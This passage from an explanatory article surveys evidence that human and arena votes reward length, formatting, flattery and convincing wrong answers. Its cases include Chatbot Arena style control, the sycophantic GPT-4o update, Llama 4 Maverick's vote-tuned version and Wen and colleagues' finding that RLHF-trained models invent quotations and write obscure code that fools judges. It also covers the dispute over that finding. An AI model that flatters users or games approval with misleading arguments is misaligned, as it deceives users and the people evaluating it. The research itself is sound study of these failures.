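A judge may also have access to everything and still miss what matters. Lang says that people may misjudge a system's work because they lack the expertise, the time or the information to assess it. The theory models only missing information, though Emmons suggested to Filan that it might extend to limited reasoning. A chess program that examines ten times as many lines of play as its opponent in effect has information about the position that the opponent lacks, even though both see the same board. The paper does not develop this idea, and the theory may not fit limited reasoning as well, because a judge who cannot follow a long calculation gains nothing from a clearer copy of it, whereas an extra camera can reveal a hidden hand.

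People may also rate a conversation before they know its consequences, a problem that *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes from the one Lang and colleagues describe. Someone may read every word of a chatbot's advice, approve of it, act on it and only then discover that it was bad. A fuller record of the conversation would not have helped them judge it better, because the consequences had not happened yet when they gave their rating.

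## What wins votes for chatbot answers: length, formatting and agreement

People comparing two chatbot answers may reward something other than a good answer, even though they can usually read every word of both. The grasping robot's raters, by contrast, could not see how far away its hand was. Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from arenas, websites that rank them by visitors' votes.

On the best-known of these sites, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a question and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. The vote records which answer the visitor preferred, which may not be the correct one.

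Arenas turn these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which in RLHF connects a rater's choices to rewards. Here it gives each model a rating. If model A has rating r(A) and model B has rating r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((r(B) − r(A)) / 400)]

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another has a 64 per cent chance of beating it, and a model rated 400 points above has odds of ten to one. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the average can be set to any number, such as 1,000. The ratings of two models that have never met can be compared as long as contests with other models link them.

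### Adding style to the ranking model

In 2024, the people running Chatbot Arena were trying to explain why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang proposed a way to separate how an answer looks from what it contains in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first published that August as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* Their method, style control, adds four features of each answer to the ranking formula: its length in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

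For each feature, the program calculates the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

z = (f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B))

Here f(A) and f(B) are, for example, the lengths of the two answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The program rescales these differences so that one unit is a typical difference between answers, and then fits

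log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where each β is a model's strength and each γ is the weight of a style feature. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. It estimates how often each model would win if the two answers always matched in length and formatting.

Because each model has its own strength term, the style weights depend on how a model's results change when its answers are longer or more formatted than usual compared with its opponents'. The weights therefore do not simply reflect that popular models write long answers.

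Length had the largest weight, 0.249, which means a typical advantage in length raised the odds of winning by about 28 per cent. Lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.03 or less. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The site's ranking has used style control by default since May 2025.

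Li and colleagues cautioned that length may correlate with quality for reasons their formula leaves out. For example, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. They planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### 137,000 French votes

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. The analysis includes only the text on the screen when the person voted, because about one conversation in nine continued afterwards.

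The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when its lead over its rival in a feature grows by one standard deviation. The second column gives estimates with each formatting feature taken separately, the third with all five included together, and the last with length and several measures of language added. All estimates account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Separately | All formatting together | With length and language |
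|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These effects on any one vote are modest. Raising even odds by 19 per cent increases the chance of winning from 50 to about 54 per cent. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to contain bold text, headers and lists, so an estimate for one feature considered separately includes some of the effect of the others.

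Vocabulary variety has the largest effect in the last column, though nobody can see it at a glance. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by moving a 50-word window through each answer and averaging the share of distinct words in the window. This measure is almost unrelated to answer length. A higher score may reflect good writing, or just more technical terms and specific detail.

Bold text, which catches the eye, raised the odds of winning by 15.8 per cent when the visitor had sent only one message before voting, but by only 3.1 per cent when they had sent two or more. The effect of varied vocabulary fell much less, from 16.2 to 13.7 per cent. The drop for bold text resembles the result of the snack experiments, in which brightness mattered less when people looked for longer. But visitors decide for themselves whether to continue, and somebody who votes after one message may have read both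 answers carefully.

Adjusting for formatting alone leaves the ranking much the same overall, but some models move many places. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th among 116 models, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 models at least ten places. In July 2026, switching on style control had an even larger effect on the site's own live ranking, which uses a different set of votes. GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st, and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th.

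Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but their judgment would rely on what they already thought of the models. As a stronger check, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that do not use votes. If style control removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should have agreed with these tests better than the raw one did. The broadest test, an index that covers 38 of the models, had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.635 with the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven tests. These differences could be due to chance, and the index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the adjustment brought the ranking closer to capability.

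### Ten newly trained chatbots

The same features had different weights in a smaller arena from the autumn of 2026. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. People at a conference and online then compared the chatbots' answers. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers, so haste is a less likely explanation for what they found. They also included pairs in which one answer was off topic, and voters passed this check 100 times out of 102.

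The agents then had three more days to improve their models, and a second round of voting followed. The table compares the weights from both rounds with those from Chatbot Arena and gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
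| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |

In the first round, lists and bold text had more weight than length, and the interval for length included zero. In the second, length had the most weight and bold text had none. The separate weights are unreliable because there were so few votes and the features overlap so much, so they don't show that voters like lists more than length. It is clearer that longer answers tended to win. In the first round, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57 per cent when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81 per cent when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

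Controlling for style narrowed the range of the ten models' ratings from 365 points to 208, so more than two-fifths of the gap between the best and the worst was associated with length and formatting. But about a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were shorter than 150 characters, roughly a sentence or two, so some of the difference that the adjustment removed may have been a deserved penalty for incomplete answers.

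### Distraction or part of the answer

NVIDIA had also trained its own chatbot from the same base model. In the second round, voters compared it with the best agent-trained chatbot 65 times, and it won 39 contests and lost 18. Yet their style-controlled ratings, which adjust for length and formatting, were almost level, at 1,054 and 1,061. These ratings are the better guide if length and formatting distracted the voters, but they hide a real difference in quality if those features made the answers more complete and easier to use.

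A little algebra shows why votes alone can't settle this. Suppose that ΔQ is the difference in quality between two answers, ΔF is the difference in formatting, and voters respond to both:

log-odds that A wins = aΔQ + bΔF

Suppose also that better answers tend to have more formatting, so that ΔQ is on average cΔF. An analyst who can measure only formatting and votes will find a weight of roughly

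γ ≈ ac + b

The first term, ac, is the effect of quality that comes with formatting, and the second, b, is the effect of the formatting itself. The 19 per cent effect of bold text in the French votes corresponds to a γ of about 0.17. This could mean that bold text sways voters and has no connection with quality (c = 0, b = 0.17), or that voters ignore it and reward only the better answers it accompanies (b = 0, ac = 0.17). More votes would make the estimate of γ more precise but would not separate the two terms. If bold text helps readers find what they need, b is not purely bias.

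There is some reason to think formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they were learning, though learning from a text is different from choosing between two. The French votes also suggest that voters consider whether formatting suits the task. When questions were roughly sorted by keyword, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1 per cent for those that seemed to ask for code and lowered them by 6.1 per cent for those that seemed to ask for writing.

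Length shows a similar pattern. Among the shorter French answers, a one-standard-deviation lead in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent among the longer ones. This is probably because very short answers often leave out something the voter wanted, while long ones seldom do. If voters simply preferred longer answers, the effect should not shrink so much.

Language models used as judges also tend to favour long answers, so researchers must again decide whether to correct for length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, point out that if people value a feature too, removing its effect from the model's scores can make them match people's scores less closely. This is a problem if the aim is to predict what people prefer, but not if that preference is a mistake the researchers want to correct.

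### What people say they want

Another approach is to ask people what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, helpfulness and creativity. Each person then had about six conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening message and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100.

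Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the model and other features held constant. Scores were 3.69 points higher for relevance to the message and 1.93 higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 lower for wording typical of refusals. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

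Whether people's stated priorities match what they reward depends on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, stated priorities did not reliably predict what people rewarded. But these features were crude. For example, the researchers used the frequency of numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative an answer was. When they instead used other participants' opinions of each model, stated priorities did match what people rewarded. People who cared more about creativity, for instance, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative.

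People's ratings were also fairly consistent with what they said about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. At least 24 per cent asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, compared with 7 per cent who asked for a shorter one. So at least some of the reward for length came from a preference people knew they had, and an understandable one, since half of the answers were under 57 words.

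Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, though the study did not check whether any of the answers were true. A longer answer may well be more informative, but it can also contain more mistakes.

### Answers with known errors

In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether people notice known errors in answers. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A confident tone is a worse distraction than bold text because readers reasonably treat it as a sign that the writer knows the subject, but a language model can produce that tone whether or not its answer is correct.

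In a similar test, Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had a language model write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. They found that biased judging let answers with factual errors do better than they deserved. Because the flaws were deliberate, the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong, which arena votes don't allow. But such flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

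The equivalent experiment on formatting would show people the same answer with and without bold text and lists. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas do this at random, and they expect formatting to affect votes more after one message than in longer conversations. Such material is not difficult to prepare. For an experiment on warmth, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) had a chatbot rewrite its own neutral answers in a warm style, so that only the tone differed.

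### Agents that trained on the votes

So far the votes have only ranked finished models. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, each agent received the questions, both models' answers and the votes from 213 to 276 contests involving its own model. The researchers told the agents what the data were but not what patterns the data contained.

Some agents found the link between length and votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed the model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone.

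The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had come last in the first round, gained the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 below. On capability tests, it closed only another 4 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot. Some of the extra length was probably a real improvement for a model that used to answer in a sentence or two.

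Other models did well without writing longer answers. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of almost the same length as before, and the best agent-trained model kept its place although its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The agents also had three more days and more computing time, so the votes may not explain all of the improvement. Across the ten models, changes in rating were not clearly related to changes in capability test scores. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while doing much worse on those tests. It also became far more likely to help with harmful requests, which votes on ordinary questions would seldom reveal. Huang and colleagues found no sign that the agents had tried to manipulate the voting.

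### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta had already shown how much tuning a model for votes could raise its score. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The version available for download was not the one that had earned this score.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons.

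The site then tested the version people could download. That version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*, and 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. On an index of capability tests, it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the places are only roughly comparable.

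Meta may not have broken any rule. Despite its title, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. LMArena tightened its policy afterwards. Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the ranking was for. The experimental version deserved its high rank if the aim was to find the model that visitors most enjoy talking to, but not if the aim was to help people choose a model to download, because they could not download that version.

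Style control would have removed only a little of the difference between the two versions. It lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth, while the public version ranked 32nd. The rest of the experimental version's advantage must have come from something other than length, headers, bold text and lists. It may have given better answers, or voters may have liked its cheerful manner. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a further adjustment the site later offered for emoji and emotional tone. Like style control, this adjustment relies on votes alone and can't separate the effect of a pleasant manner from that of a good answer that happens to have one.

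### The flattering GPT-4o update

The same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Users noticed the excessive praise, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the old version the next day.

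OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

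The thumbs data were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious test of its effect.

Before the launch, the company ran its usual automatic tests and tried the new model on a small number of users. The results looked good, but none of the automatic tests measured flattery. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had the same weakness as the training signal. If people give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the change then looks like an improvement in any test that uses the same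 kind of rating. More feedback of this kind would not have helped, unlike in the Pong experiment, where the reward model's predictions were at fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It now says it will block a launch over concerns like these even when the measurements look good. People who reacted quickly to single answers favoured the update, while experts who spent longer with the model had doubts. The problem became clear after the public had used it for a weekend.

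### Do people rate agreement higher?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the link between flattery and ratings directly. They first asked 11 leading models about 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models supported the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted forum reply said that people should take their rubbish home if there are no bins, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

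Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeable or a critical version.

People rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. But these replies made people 25 to 62 per cent more sure that they were in the right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

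The experiments with imagined quarrels give stronger evidence that the higher-rated reply was worse, because there the forum had judged the person to be at fault. A forum's verdict can be wrong, but it is independent of the person asking. The live chats were more realistic, and people still preferred agreement, but nobody knew who had been right. All the replies either supported or criticised the person, so the experiments don't show how people would rate a tactful answer that did some of each.

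Friendliness does not seem to explain the result. One experiment also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like, with no significant effect on rated quality. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no significant difference in preference between a friendly chatbot and a direct one. Neither result rules out a small effect of tone, but agreement mattered more than warmth in the quarrels. Making a flattering model sound less gushing would probably not be enough.

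People's ratings also depended on who they thought had written the reply. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the wording was the same. Participants who thought a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but its support still made them surer that they were in the right.

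The researchers also read participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel. After a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeable one. The person who was owed an apology does not rate the answer, so a thumbs-up from the person who asked for advice would not show that the apology was missing.

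## Wrong answers that convince: the evidence and the dispute

Reading tests and programming problems have right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on human approval. Ratings of advice about private quarrels cannot show how often people end up mistaken, because nobody can look up who was right.

People who accept a persuasive wrong answer have read the faulty reasoning and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the snack experiments, by contrast, people chose the brighter option when they had hardly had time to look at the alternative. The grasping robot's raters had time to look, but the camera could not show them the gap between hand and object.

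The mistake need not be careless. Suppose that a system answers half its questions correctly, and gives a coherent argument for 80 per cent of its right answers but only 40 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a coherently argued answer is right = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2 to 1

A judge who accepts coherent arguments is using good evidence, and has a false positive rate of 40 per cent. Suppose that training on approval makes the system argue as coherently for its wrong answers as for its right ones. The second ratio becomes 0.8 / 0.8, the odds fall to even, and the judge's false positive rate doubles to 80 per cent. Rereading the arguments would not help, because their coherence no longer depends on whether the answer is right, so the judge would have to check the answer against something other than the argument.

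### Three rewards

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards, each of which gives a score to an output:

- The true reward is what the developers want, here whether an answer or a program is correct. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training.
- The human reward is the verdict of an individual person with limited time.
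- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, such as a reward model.

The policy may raise the training reward without raising the true reward, and people often notice when this happens. For example, one earlier system learned to write summaries that scored well on a formula but were barely readable. Wen and colleagues worried about cases that are harder to notice. A training reward fitted to human judgments may share people's weaknesses, so an output that exploits the reward model may also fool a person. This isn't guaranteed, because the policy never receives a score from the people who will later judge it.

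Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Other researchers had already produced misleading models by telling them to deceive, training them on bad examples or giving them rewards designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also produce misleading models. The later dispute is mostly about whether their training was ordinary.

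### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled each right answer. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

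Two small models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, first learned from examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with three different training rewards:

1. For reading, a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments, which came from an earlier study of debate.
2. Also for reading, a general reward model fitted to about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.
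3. For programming, a formula that gave a program 1 point if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 if it did not.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the model on a formula that imitates a human rater, because they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, and the formula was designed to imitate this. Its evaluations correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's evaluations (0.63).

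The judges were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in view. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They earned more for correct verdicts. After a trial round, the researchers had dismissed 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers for faults such as carelessness, cheating or agreeing with everything, so the remaining judges were probably harder to mislead than an average rater.

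| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers. The false positive rates cover only the roughly 100 questions in each case that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

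Laziness does not explain the rise in errors either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71 per cent of judges with the first reward, 76 per cent with the second and 90 per cent with the third, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. There were only ten programmers, though, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

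### How the wrong outputs convinced

The model invented evidence for its answers both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One question was about what would follow from redirecting money to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' savings. After training, it defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of exact figures, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the trained model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked. The model's arguments before training also had obvious flaws more often, such as defending answer A at the start and B at the end.

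Readers have to check the passage to confirm that a quotation is invented, so those who accept one may have missed the evidence rather than misjudged it. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a reader with three minutes sees perhaps a fifth of it. Some of the extra mistakes on the reading task may therefore have come from a lack of time.

The programs are a clearer case because they were much shorter, and the judge could read them in full and run them. Faulty programs from the original model usually failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one example, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set of tests, but not the original model's, which passed 58.3 per cent.

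The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They used fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more tangled loops and conditions. When judges couldn't follow the code, they relied on tests instead, and the programs passed them. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the faulty outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The same kind of probe had scored 99.3 per cent (guessing scores 50) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing, perhaps because nothing inside the model distinguished its wrong outputs from its right ones.

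### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, which gave the model a point only for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the rewards that stood in for human judges.

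The control is good evidence that whether reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs convincing depends on what it rewards. The comparison is less clear on the reading task, because the true reward ignored the arguments. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to improve them, and judges often answered that they were unsure. A fairer control might also have rewarded good arguments, but only when the answer was right. On the programming task, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

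### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to extend this work but instead disputed it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had accepted the original paper. They reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and, as reported, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's model already answered B to 88.5 per cent of questions before reinforcement learning.

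The code suggested a possible explanation, which is that the policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these fragments contained enough to determine the right answer, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent as insufficient. GPT-4o answered 92 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full story, so its ratings are some evidence that the fragments lacked the necessary information.

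The reward models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, but were not given the story, so they could not assess whether the policy's answer was right. The policy itself was seldom able to work out the right answer. Training could therefore improve little except how right the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions neither restriction. The paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without a passage. But it lists the policy's inputs the same way, even though the policy saw part of the story, so most readers would assume the list was abbreviated.

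### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then corrected these faults and trained a new model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The reward model's instructions also marked each quotation as verified or unverified, which made invented evidence easier to penalise.

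Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, while in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50. The training curve in their appendix runs from 36 to 70 per cent. Both starting figures are at or below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The general reward model, fitted to votes on chatbot answers, worked fairly well for training reading comprehension once its input included the text.

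This is one repaired run of one of the three settings. Each run used eight large processors for about three days, and the researchers had a small academic budget. They changed several things at once, so they also tried the new model and prompts with the old cuts to the story restored for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as one would expect, but even with these cuts the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

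That result suggests that the original finding is fragile, since changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the fall in accuracy. It also contradicts the summary by Chandna and colleagues, which attributes the fall entirely to the missing text. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must also have contributed to the fall.

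Their test was also stricter than the original claim. They counted a run as gaming only if the reward went up and accuracy went down, but the claim requires only that people approve more while correctness stays the same. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays at the level of guessing could still be making wrong answers more convincing, and only a test with human judges could show whether it was.

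Chandna and colleagues did not use human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining mistakes are. Suppose that people accepted 46.7 per cent of its wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards, as in the original experiment. Wrong answers that people accept would then go from

0.51 × 0.467 = 24 per cent of all answers

to

0.28 × 0.702 = 20 per cent of all answers

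People would be misled a little less often overall because there would be far fewer wrong answers, although each one would be more likely to convince them. Accuracy and the false positive rate can therefore rise together, and the repaired run measured only accuracy.

### Do hurried judges have the story?

The original team regards the restrictions as part of the design. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team replied that shortened texts and limited information are realistic conditions for human evaluation, and that judges in the earlier debate study did not have the full text either. A person with a few minutes cannot check a long text for every answer they rate, so a reward model without the text can stand in for that person.

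This argument has some merit. Paid raters assess answers about documents they have not read, and the experiment's readers had time for only part of each passage. But those readers had the passage beside them and could search it for a name or a quotation, while the reward model could not check anything. The judges in the debate study also had other aids that the reward model lacked. The task-specific reward model was trained on data from people in the debate study who were told to do their best without a time limit, so it is an odd stand-in for a hurried judge.

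The reply is even weaker as a defence of how little the policy saw. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about stories would not normally withhold nine-tenths of the story. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens was slightly too small for the average passage, but the policy could have seen most of it. Other developers may cut texts this way to save computing time, and if they do, they run the same risk as in the experiment.

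People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models on the reading task, and the re-examination does not challenge those counts. But the claim that standard RLHF produced this result has lost its support. The experiment shows what happens when a system that usually cannot know the answer learns from a judge that cannot check it. This can also happen outside the laboratory, for example with questions about obscure facts or the future. When the system can learn to answer correctly and the reward model can partly recognise correct answers, answering correctly may be the easier way to earn approval, as it seems to have been in the repaired run.

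Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback, such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update. They question how far the incentive takes effect when the feedback comes from paid raters in a well-run training process.

### The programming result

The objection about the missing story does not apply to programming, where the problem description is the only context. Some problems were also cut short, but by less. The policy saw at most 384 tokens of each problem, which truncated 30 to 35 per cent of them, and its programs could be no longer than 384 tokens.

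Chandna and colleagues suggest that the second limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. That could account for some of the missing helper functions, but it explains less well why faulty programs passed the judges' own tests. The training reward is a simpler explanation for that. A program earned full marks for passing two simple tests, and people also check programs with a few simple tests, so programs that earned full marks tended to pass the judges' checks too.

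Nobody has repeated the programming experiment with longer inputs and outputs. For now, it is better evidence than the reading experiment, because the policy received most problems in full and the control showed that a better reward could raise correctness. It also supports a narrower conclusion, since the programs exploited a deliberately lenient formula and ten students were lenient in the same way. Real projects often have larger sets of tests, and the judges were misled much less when the reward used all 34 tests.

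### A prosecutor with a model for a jury

In the experiments so far, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval. Training a model to persuade directly should show the effect more plainly, and Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence in a case. Another played the juror and, after each of three speeches, gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially

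reward = juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

plus a small bonus for using the right format. Its instructions told it to be honest about the evidence, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

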